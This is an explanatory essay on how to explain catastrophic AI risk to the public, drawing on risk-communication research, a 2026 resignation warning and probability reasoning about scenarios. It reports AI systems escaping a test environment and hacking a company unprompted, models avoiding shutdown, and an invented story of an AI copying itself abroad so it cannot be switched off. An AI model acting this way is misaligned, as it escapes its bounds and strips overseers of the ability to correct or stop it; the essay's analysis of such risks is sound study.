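# Explaining Catastrophic AI Risk to the Public: Being Clear and Being Believed

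## What does the public have to be told, and why is it hard to be both clear and believed?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths, or a loss of human control, on the scale of a whole civilisation, with human extinction as the extreme case. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing, and recent progress in AI has revived it. Specialists disagree about the risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes one camp that finds extinction plausible and another that expects that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

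Anyone who explains catastrophic AI risk to the public, whether to warn people or to tell them that the warnings are overblown, has to be both clear and believable. Achieving one can make the other harder.

### The terms and the chain of claims

Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Chess programs are already far better than the best human players, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have the same kind of lead in science, business, persuasion and war.

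Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a small, harmless example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had never distinguished getting the coin from going to that spot, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. "Goal" here means only an outcome that the system keeps steering towards, and does not imply wishes or feelings.

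Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In misuse, the AI may do exactly what its user asks, but the user is deliberately using it to do great harm, for instance by having it help make a biological weapon.

An explanation of how AI by itself could bring about a catastrophe has to carry four claims:

1. AI becomes very capable, probably more capable than people.
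2. Its goals are not the ones its makers intended.
3. It gains the means to act in the world.
4. People cannot stop it.

*The Problem* gives a full-length version of the argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, published it in 2025. MIRI's researchers see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, since computers tend to overtake people soon after they can do a task at all. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to beating every human player in three days. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks has to work around obstacles, as a chess program does when its opponent spoils a plan, and an engineer who tries to switch the system off or change its goal is one more obstacle. MIRI argues that developers cannot reliably choose that goal, because training rewards visible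 behaviour and leaves its causes unknown. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and power, which brings the system into conflict with people who need the same resources to live. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not step in.

Bengio and colleagues give a similar list but don't draw that conclusion. In their account, loss of control requires sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a setting that offers the opportunity. Opportunity deserves more room in popular explanations than it usually gets, because many people first ask how a program inside a computer could hurt anybody. That depends on what its owners connect it to. An AI system that can rent computing power, run code and move money has opportunities to do harm that a customer service chatbot lacks.

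A sceptic needs to reject only one of the four claims to reject the conclusion. Misuse requires a different argument, because a malicious person supplies the bad goal and nobody has to believe anything about misalignment. An explainer who switches between the two arguments partway through is likely to lose people who had been following.

### Following a message and believing it

Comprehensibility is how well a reader without training can follow a message and restate it correctly. Restating matters because people often seem to follow things they could not repeat. Credibility is how believable an audience finds a message or the person giving it.

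A message can be clear and believed without being accurate. In *Measuring message credibility*, Appelman and Sundar built a scale that asks people how well "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a news story's content. Even the "accurate" rating records a reader's impression. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages, some with a BBC News label and some with no source. The label made messages more credible, and people responded to false messages that carried it just as they did to true ones. A warning of AI catastrophe or a reassurance about it can likewise be believable and wrong.

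The experiment also shows that a speaker's standing affects how people receive the message. *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, by Renn and Levine, distinguishes trust in a particular message from confidence in a communicator, which builds up as earlier trust turns out to be justified. (Ortwin Renn is a German sociologist whose work on disputes over nuclear power and chemicals has influenced much of this field.) Trust has five ingredients in their account: perceived competence, objectivity, fairness to other views, consistency and good will. A surplus of one can make up for a lack of another, so someone who works for an AI company and cannot pass as disinterested may still earn trust by giving the objections a fair hearing.

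People can also change their minds without understanding more. Renn and Levine report that in older persuasion research, highly credible speakers changed more opinions than other speakers did, but their listeners learned no more of the message. Most of those experiments used students in laboratories, many of them in the 1950s and 1960s, so the finding is only a reasonable hypothesis for AI risk. The same literature suggests that people who lack the ability or motivation to weigh arguments judge by cues instead, such as who is speaking, how likeable the speaker is, how long the message is, and which striking words it contains. If an expert's explanation is too hard to follow, the audience will therefore still form an opinion, but on some other basis, such as a half-remembered film about robots.

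In *Concepts and guidelines for risk communication*, Renn recommends simplifying a message as much as accuracy allows, because audiences will simplify it anyway and do it less well. But he would keep how people reached a decision, which values they applied, and what remains uncertain. Leaving these out reduces trust. The uncertainty about a familiar hazard may fit in a sentence at the end, but it is a large part of what there is to say about catastrophic AI risk, so even a good short explanation has to give it an awkward amount of space.

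### Why a flood is easier to explain

A town on a river has had floods before. Older residents remember the last one, and engineers can show how high it reached and use records to estimate how often floods will return. Epidemics are less regular, but everybody has been ill, and most adults have lived through a pandemic.

No AI system has ever caused a catastrophe of this kind, so the most persuasive evidence is missing and people cannot learn in the usual way, by trial and error. The lecture slides *Governing and communicating risks in a post truth era* list the failure of trial and error among the problems of global, interconnected risks, and note that people rely on trust where they have no direct experience. *Risk Communication for Chemical Product Risks* (Renn and Kastenholz, 2000) explains that experts combine the size of a harm with its probability, whereas lay people also weigh dread,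 familiarity, control and whether they chose the exposure. For AI, experts have no series of past catastrophes on which to base the probability. The lay criteria conflict, since extinction is about as dreadful and involuntary as a harm can be, while the chatbot on one's phone is familiar, useful and easy to close.

AI systems are also unfamiliar to the public. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), who think the fear of an AI takeover is exaggerated, observe in *Are the robots taking over?* that some lay people treat AI and robots as the same thing. MIRI makes a similar complaint, that people think of AI as something familiar, such as an unintelligent machine or an intelligent human, instead of considering it on its own terms. Hilliard and colleagues think misunderstanding feeds groundless fear, while MIRI thinks it hides a real danger. Both would probably agree that an explainer cannot assume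 the audience has the right idea of what AI is.

The risk is also hard to explain because it lies in the future. Renn and Kastenholz count delay among the reasons chemical risks are hard to communicate, and superintelligence, unlike those chemicals, does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 report on warning signs, notes that policy circles often treat loss of control as close to science fiction. The institute expects it to emerge gradually, which may be more plausible than a sudden revolt but gives people explaining the risk no obvious moment to point to.

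Expert disagreement makes it even harder to be both clear and believed. MIRI puts the risk at more than 90% if governments do nothing, while Hilliard and colleagues cite forecasts of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. These figures are not quite comparable, because the forecasts don't share MIRI's condition and are now several years old, predating much of the recent progress. A newspaper reader will see only that the experts disagree widely. Renn finds that the news media tend to present opposing sides together regardless of how much evidence each has. Bengio and colleagues, whose task was to summarize the science for governments, call the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

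### Three ways of presenting the risk

Explanations of catastrophic AI risk mostly take one of three forms, and many mix them. The samples below are invented.

A formal framing presents the risk as numbered premises, a model or probabilities. For example, a speaker might say, "If developers build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and its goals differ from the ones they intended, then it will probably resist correction and succeed. I think there is a 50% chance that they build it and, if they do, a 50% chance that its goals differ, so the chance of both is 25%."

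A cartoon framing uses a deliberately simplified or exaggerated picture. The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine with one trivial goal: "A factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as it can. It turns the whole planet into paperclips, the owner included."

A narrative framing tells a story with actors, dates and events, for example: "In March the company let its new AI run the servers overnight, and by May the system had copied itself to four countries. By the time an engineer noticed in June, hospitals and banks depended on it, and nobody would give the order to shut it down."

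The formal sample shows its reasoning, so a critic can say which premise is wrong, but many readers won't finish it. The paperclip example takes seconds to grasp but sounds silly. The story answers "how, exactly?", a question at the centre of a debate in September 2026, but it relies on details that nobody can know. Researchers have begun to test messages about AI risk in survey experiments, so writers can choose between the forms partly on evidence. In practice, writers combine them. MIRI's text is a series of numbered claims, with a slogan in the middle about an AI that neither loves nor hates you but has another use for your atoms.

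### What clearer facts cannot settle

All three framings can fail with an audience that fully understands them, because the audience may be arguing about something else. Renn and Levine, adapting a scheme by Steve Rayner and Robin Cantor, divide disputes over risk into three levels. On the factual level, people argue about how likely a harm is and how large it would be, and data can win trust. On the institutional level, they argue about vested interests, who bears the risk and who benefits, and whether the people in charge have earned confidence. Trust here depends on a record of competent management and openness to public demands. On the level of values, they argue about how society should develop, and neither expertise nor a good record is enough without some more basic agreement.

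For AI, the first level covers factual questions, such as whether a system could copy itself to other computers. The second covers trust in institutions, such as whether the company would tell anyone if that happened. The third covers values, such as whether anybody should be allowed to build a superintelligence at all. The four-claim chain belongs almost entirely to the first level, however well someone explains it.

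People do not say which level they are arguing on. The OECD (2002), in guidance on chemical risks that Renn helped to draft, warns that many disputes look technical when the real conflict is about institutions or world-views. In its example, neighbours of a mobile phone mast talk about radiation and long-term illness, but many also object that nobody asked them and that they carry the risk even if they own no phone, and a better leaflet on radiation does not address those objections.

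The arguments over AI have the same mixture. A good part of MIRI's case is institutional, such as its account of how OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and disbanded it ten months later. In demanding a worldwide halt, MIRI also asks people to weigh safety against whatever they hope to gain from AI. A reader could accept every technical step and still reject the halt, out of hope for medical cures or distrust of whoever would enforce it. Hilliard and colleagues, who argue in the other direction, blame much of the fear on a lack of education about AI. That is a factual-level diagnosis, but their remedies go beyond education to include monitoring of AI systems and civic engagement.

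Renn and Levine concede that the level of values is hard to test empirically, and that most research on building trust concerns the other two levels. Their main example is a single case, nuclear power in Sweden. A referendum there limited its growth and so allowed the debate to return to technical and organisational questions, but no country has held such a vote on superintelligence.

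## What happened when people asked how AI could kill everyone?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model picks up its basic abilities. He wrote that both companies were gambling with people's lives, and that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, publicly agreed minutes later and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes Hubinger's admission that nobody at the company yet has a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

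Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what other people believe. It gives the public a reason to worry if they trust those people, but it doesn't explain what would happen. He came closest to explaining this when he predicted systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", according to PBS. That prediction covers two of the four claims in the chain, capability and the means to act. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, writing in a personal capacity, addressed goals, saying that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they like, the way they can with ordinary software.

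The thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS. Two days later it had more than 150 million views, and Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* later reported X's own figure of 171 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared this with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. View counts measure how often a post appeared on a screen and don't show whether anyone understood or believed it.

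Some details changed in the retelling. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes Coxon as warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade", which moves his deadline from about 2030 to 2036. A bigger problem was confusion over what "AI" meant. In a follow-up quoted by NDTV, Hubinger said he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help until one is superintelligent.

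In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport rejects the warning but tries to be more exact than the people giving it. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again. He suggests that Hubinger is probably talking about agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and that run unsupervised for days. A reader could easily repeat this account, but it describes that summer's hacking incidents, while Hubinger was worried about something that does not exist yet.

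### What people wanted to know

The comedian Josh Johnson wanted the people giving the warnings to "just say it". RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026) collected similar replies from X. One person asked how AI could do it without a nuclear or biological weapon, and complained that nobody seemed able to be specific. Another asked, "Who is the physical actuator there?", meaning what would do the killing, since software has no body. Others had objections that a better account of the mechanism would not have addressed. One thought a slowdown would hand the lead to China, and another did not want to give up a possible utopia over a small chance of disaster.

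Coxon had a chance to answer this question on television two days after he resigned. He said that a sufficiently advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", CBS News reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. He pointed out that people already connect ChatGPT to things like light bulbs, and asked viewers to imagine an AI that refuses to turn on the light. The example shows how software can control objects in a home, but Coxon went on to bioweapons without explaining how that control could lead to extinction.

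Coxon had more success with a real event. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its systems had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Jon Stewart asked Coxon on *The Daily Show* in October when he first saw the danger, he talked about that hack and stressed that nobody had told the systems to do it. RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026) reports that Stewart was "dumbstruck". One host's reaction is weak evidence, but Stewart did not have to imagine the hack because it had already happened.

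Some reporters wanted another kind of detail. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no proof and did not tell people what to do. She wanted emails, screenshots and the names of projects to shut down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News noted that he had revealed nothing about the companies that was not already public. These complaints about evidence of misconduct belong to the institutional level of a risk dispute, so even a perfect account of how a superintelligence might kill people would not have satisfied Lorenz.

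At least in their public statements, politicians hardly asked how AI could kill everyone. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found dozens of members of the US Congress calling for urgent action, with proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who bring such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later, President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

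Senator Josh Hawley avoided the question by making a proposal that people can understand and vote for without an extinction scenario. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes a hearing on 30 September at which he said he did not know whether the existential warnings were accurate. He wanted to make companies pay when their agents crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank.

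### Six answers

Several writers took up the question that month. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) answered it in Axios the day after Coxon resigned. Sam Schechner's explainer for the Wall Street Journal also ran in the Hindustan Times as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. The news agency AFP put the question to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for an article that Prothom Alo ran as *Doomsday tech*. A CNN story carried by Scripps News presented both believers and doubters. Noah Smith replied to the sceptics on his blog, Noahpinion. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, ranked five scenarios in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*.

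| Answer | Route to catastrophe | How specific | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribner, Axios | People use AI to make weapons, or a rogue system attacks infrastructure | Names types of harm, mostly "in theory" | How wrecked infrastructure leads to everyone's death |
| Schechner, in the Hindustan Times | Misuse, or an AI that spreads a disease or tricks two nuclear powers into war | A line per scenario, plus laboratory findings on models that avoid shutdown | How a model gets from copying itself to obtaining a weapon |
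| Russell, in Prothom Alo | Robots that make and spread pathogens, a nuclear war, or something nobody has thought of | A line each, with some of the means named | Where the AI gets the robots |
| CNN, in Scripps News | Disease, robots or nuclear weapons | The most detailed on obstacles | How an AI that starts with almost nothing acquires an arsenal |
| Smith, Noahpinion | An engineered virus | One route, with a culprit and a motive | How a design becomes a virus that works |
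| Walsh, CNA | Five routes, ending with social collapse | A paragraph each, with objections | Why a broken society would leave no survivors |

The public had asked how AI could kill everyone, but most of these answers explain how it could kill a great many people. Walsh notes that Covid-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, and that the plague killed more than a third of Europe's population. He thinks today's nuclear stockpiles could perhaps kill half of us, mainly through famine. He therefore objects to the biological and nuclear routes because people would survive, but his objection allows for billions of deaths. Lambert (2026) makes the distinction explicit in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to discuss, but thinks AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure deserve a debate. The claim that AI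 could kill "everyone" is much harder to defend than the claim that it could kill "millions", and in September most people heard the harder claim.

Walsh orders his scenarios roughly from vague to precise, and argues that this is also the order from least to most probable. He begins with the idea that we cannot know what a superintelligence would do, moves on to the paperclip machine (which he thinks confuses intelligence with power), bioweapons and nuclear war, and ends with a society that AI breaks through job losses, misinformation and fake companionship. The order is his own judgement and isn't based on numbers. The final scenario is also not obviously the most precise, because it has no first event and no date. It may sound likelier because readers are already familiar with its elements.

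Several believers prefer the vaguest answer on his list. Russell told AFP that if you asked chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out, they probably couldn't give you all the right answers. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told CNN that he fears an AI that doesn't need to take our nuclear weapons, because it can start from almost nothing and develop something better. This is reasonable if you already accept that superintelligence is coming, but to someone who has just asked how software could kill them, it sounds as if Soares has declined to answer. Walsh calls the argument an annoying catch-22.

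The two sides even drew opposite lessons from the same example, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that Stuxnet got in only because someone carried it in on a USB drive. Walsh mentions Stuxnet to show that such isolation can fail. Both are right that the worm needed a human helper inside. Khlaaf's point is that an AI would need one too, and Walsh's is that attackers have found one before.

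### The argument over biology

Engineered disease is the only method that appears in all six answers. It is easy to follow because epidemics are familiar, and it seems to explain how an AI without a body could kill people. Smith calls it a clear and simple answer.

Thomas Larsen is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI. He told CNN that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and he finds it "very easy" to imagine a much smarter system tricking a scientist into making and releasing something deadly. Soares thinks an AI might do this without a scientist, by using an automated laboratory.

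Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told the same reporter that a design is only the first step. He compared the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. If the work weren't this hard, he said, designing drugs would be easy. An AI would also have to get past the laws and supply controls that already stop people from making weapons whose principles are public.

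Smith had heard similar doubts from biologists, and he urges his readers to ignore them. He argues that experts know how hard a problem is for humans and mistake that for how hard it is in itself. For decades researchers largely failed to make computers understand language, until language models did it. Shortly before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, forecasters gave it only a small chance of doing so soon.

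Smith's argument doesn't answer Xing's main point, which was about making the virus and spreading it. Smith's examples are about working something out, and a proof or a translation requires no materials, laboratory or accomplices. They do count against biologists who say that AI could never design such a virus from the data we have, but the evidence from mathematics is much weaker when it comes to making and spreading one. Larsen's story comes closer because it says who would do the physical work, but a person deceived by an AI would still have to succeed at a job that Xing thinks would probably fail. Their disagreement is about how far intelligence can substitute for experiments, equipment and helpers. A non-specialist could understand that question, but none of the three put it to the public that way.

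Smith makes another argument that Xing's objection does not refute. If mathematicians underestimate AI, the result is some surprising mathematics, but if biologists underestimate it, everybody could die. This is a reason to guard laboratories even if the biologists are probably right. Readers can accept this argument without distrusting any expert, and it takes much less imagination than a story about a doomsday virus.

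His scenario also blurs who is to blame. He first describes an angry teenager using a superintelligent AI to obtain the virus, which is misuse. He then adds that a rogue swarm of AI agents might obtain the same virus to cheat on a test, which is loss of control. A safeguard against the teenager, such as refusing his request, would not stop agents that act on their own.

### Could anything prove the warnings wrong?

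Khlaaf made a more general complaint, telling CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that without this they become like religious arguments. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. VandeHei and Allen thought Congress should take the warnings seriously, but conceded in the same article that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

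She has a strong case against the headline claims. Coxon said that AI *could* kill us all by the end of the decade, so survival to 2030 would not prove him wrong. Giving a percentage does not help much. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such figures are "absolutely unscientific". Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another at 0.1%, and you think each is equally likely to be right. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts after an extinction, so they could only be checked if humanity survived. The first forecaster gave survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so after ten years your confidence in the first should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

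Researchers can test for the steps on the way to a catastrophe. CNN's reporter contrasted the AI warnings with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years, where anyone can ask whether his company has a vehicle or a lander. Similar questions can be asked about AI. Scribner lists what a system would have to get much better at, all of which can be tested: planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and the Hugging Face break-in later gave both sides something new to argue about. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon as saying that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. This would be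 a testable forecast if he had said "will" instead of "could" and listed what would count as out of control.

Soares's position is the hardest to defend. If the method is beyond human imagination, ruling out disease, robots and nuclear weapons does nothing to refute him, because there is always another method that nobody has thought of. People can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without predicting the moves. But that prediction rests on a long record of games between strong and weak players, and there is no such record for humanity against a superintelligence.

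Khlaaf's test is just as awkward for people who reassure the public. Almost nothing short of extinction would disprove Lambert's view that extinction is too unlikely to discuss. Xing's confidence in supply controls is based on how well they have worked against humans, but the two sides disagree about whether they would work against something much cleverer.

### Why this warning spread

Nobody has tested why Coxon's thread spread so much further than earlier warnings, so commentators' explanations are conjecture. Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, suggests that years of warnings had failed to catch on because the public wasn't receptive. The Hugging Face hack and the Navier–Stokes result then changed the public mood, and Coxon happened to post the next warning. Lambert adds that frightening messages attract attention. Smith isn't sure, but suggests that the cause may have been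 much the same two events, or a general sense that AI had become obviously smarter.

Earlier warnings were frightening too, so fear cannot be the whole explanation. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate with far more standing than Coxon, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger and later put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. The hack doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation either. Lichtenberg notes that in July, after the hack became public, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for ways to slow development, but the political response was far weaker than September's. He suspects that a growing backlash against data centres had made people more willing to hear bad news about AI. Forlini partly credits Coxon's confident tone and Hubinger's quick agreement.

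Preparation may have helped the thread spread. According to Kleine Zeitung, Coxon told CNN that he had revised it several times with a friend and hoped it would go "a bit viral", and he asked about ten people to share it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. Lambert notes that the Wall Street Journal also had an exclusive story ready. Some critics suspected a planned campaign by the industry or its opponents, but Lambert regards the episode as ordinary publicity that got out of hand.

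Lichtenberg also refers to the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the 171 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right or that he was more believable than Sharma.

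## Does adding detail make a scenario more convincing or less likely?

Most of the people who asked in September how AI could kill everyone were asking for details. Supplying details makes a risk scenario easier to picture and often easier to believe. But each added detail is another thing that has to come true, so it can never make the scenario more likely and nearly always makes it less so.

### The rule and how people break it

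The chance that A and B both happen is never higher than the chance that A happens, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because A happens in every case where both do. For example, rain and late trains tomorrow cannot be more likely than rain tomorrow. The rule holds even when B is a cause of A.

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination more likely than one of its parts. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reported dozens of tests of it on more than 3,000 people. In the most famous one, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and 85% judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller".

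Another of their tests is much closer to the way people talk about AI. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second estimate should have been lower, but it was more than three times as high. These estimates are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than an ordinary average. The more detailed scenario also got the higher estimate in a question about oil and in one about a flood, which 245 students answered.

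| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a US–Soviet break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% drop in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same drop: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

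An added detail makes a scenario more convincing largely because it seems to explain the outcome. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought it likelier that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., only 29% thought the combination likelier. A motive can have a similar effect. Students thought it likelier that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted. The motive of an AI that copies itself to other computers so that nobody can switch it off would seem to meet all three conditions.

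It is less clear which of the two Istanbul groups was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that because each group saw only one question, nobody could have taken the short version to mean "a break without an invasion", so that misreading can't explain the difference. But the second group had just read about a way relations might collapse, and the first group may not have thought of it. Perhaps the first group's 0.14% was too low and the second group's 0.47% was not too high. Tversky and Kahneman allow that people may underestimate the short version or overestimate the detailed one. So if somebody's estimate of catastrophic AI risk jumps after a vivid story, the story may have misled them or shown them something they had overlooked, and we can't tell which from the size of the jump.

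Sometimes a small change in wording makes this mistake less common. In another version of the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25% made the error when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they also had to estimate first how many were over 55. A writer could similarly ask readers to imagine 100 futures with superintelligence and estimate in how many of them each step happens. This may work less well, because 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men in a survey.

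### One story and many routes

Take a story like the invented one in which a company lets its new AI run the servers. The AI copies itself abroad, nobody notices for weeks, hospitals and banks come to depend on it, and nobody gives the order to shut it down. That makes five steps. Suppose each has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. Every step is likely and the story as a whole is not. (The premises of a formal argument multiply in the same way.)

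Placing the company in California makes the story a little easier to picture, but if there is a 50% chance that the company would be there, the story's probability falls to about 16%. The danger is the same, since the hospitals would be in just as much trouble if the company were in Texas.

Neither figure is the probability that people lose control of AI, because each covers only one way that could happen. Suppose three independent routes lead to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves 27% for at least one. A sceptic could correctly call each route unlikely and still be wrong to feel safe. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who use scenarios to judge probability make this mistake, giving too much weight to an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, and too little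 to an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

This total depends on the three routes being independent. If they could only happen together, the total would be 10%, and if no two could happen together, it would be 30%. The routes in AI scenarios usually have something in common. For example, an engineered virus, a nuclear war and an attack on power grids may all require a misaligned AI that people cannot stop. Suppose such an AI has a 30% chance of existing and, if it does exist, each route has an independent one-in-three chance of happening. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 0.3 × (1 − (2/3)³), or about 21%. Someone who thinks such an AI will never exist should put the total at zero, however many weapons are listed. A longer list of methods is therefore a good answer to someone who only doubts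 that a virus would work, but not to someone who doubts misalignment.

A single story illustrates a class of outcomes but doesn't measure how probable the class is. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. A single scenario sets a lower bound. If you give one story of catastrophe a 2% chance, you have to give catastrophe as a whole at least 2%, but you may give it far more. Because other stories could also lead to catastrophe, a mistake in one shows very little about the whole class, unless it is in a step that every other route also needs.

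Toby Walsh's ranking in CNA, which runs from vague to precise and, he argues, from least to most probable, may also break the rule. His vaguest scenario is that a superintelligence would do something we cannot imagine. If this means that AI kills everyone by some unspecified method, it includes his bioweapon and nuclear war scenarios, so it cannot be less probable than either. His order is possible only if he means a method that nobody has thought of. Readers could easily take it the first way, since "we don't know how it would do it" fits both meanings.

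### Burdensome details and good stories

In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Yudkowsky, who later became famous for warning about AI, advises readers to guard against overloaded scenarios by taking a prediction apart and asking of each piece, "How do we know this detail?" His example is a futurist who describes a slide into war fought with nanotechnology that begins when China rejects an arms control agreement, and he asks why it has to be China.

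He also suggests measuring improbability in coin tosses. If one claim is as unlikely as calling one toss correctly (1 in 2) and another is as unlikely as calling four in a row (1 in 16), then both being true is as unlikely as calling five in a row (1 in 32), so the improbabilities add up. He says people tend to average them instead, which makes an implausible claim seem more likely when it appears beside a plausible one. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because an average is never higher than every value in it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner's chances, 48% ranked a combination of two results as more likely than either result alone.

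In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that futurists mostly mean "something like this will happen". The reader argued that *Frankenstein* has practically no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments to people who would get nothing from an abstract warning. The reader admitted that some of them will mistake the invented details for the claim itself. I think both points apply to stories about AI, and that the second is more awkward for writers because they can't control which parts people remember.

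In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related problem, which he calls good-story bias. If films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, he argues, we will overrate the likelihood of futures that make good stories, because they feel familiar. For example, nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nobody to replace it, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch. Yet Bostrom thinks such an extinction may be much more probable than a future in which heroes fight off an army of robots.

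Unlike the conjunction fallacy, good-story bias needs no extra detail, so it can make even a one-sentence scenario about a robot uprising seem more likely. Bostrom recommends giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones, and he thinks this correction might raise the estimate of total risk as well as change how that risk is divided among scenarios. However, he offers the bias as a supposition and calls the research on how people perceive risk "rather messy". Sceptics can use the bias to argue that decades of films have made an AI takeover seem more realistic than it is, while believers in the risk can argue that the same films have led people to expect a warning and a fair fight.

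A writer can at least check which parts of a scenario are there for the sake of the plot. In the invented story about the servers, an engineer notices the problem in June. Stories need someone to notice, but a real loss of control might go unnoticed.

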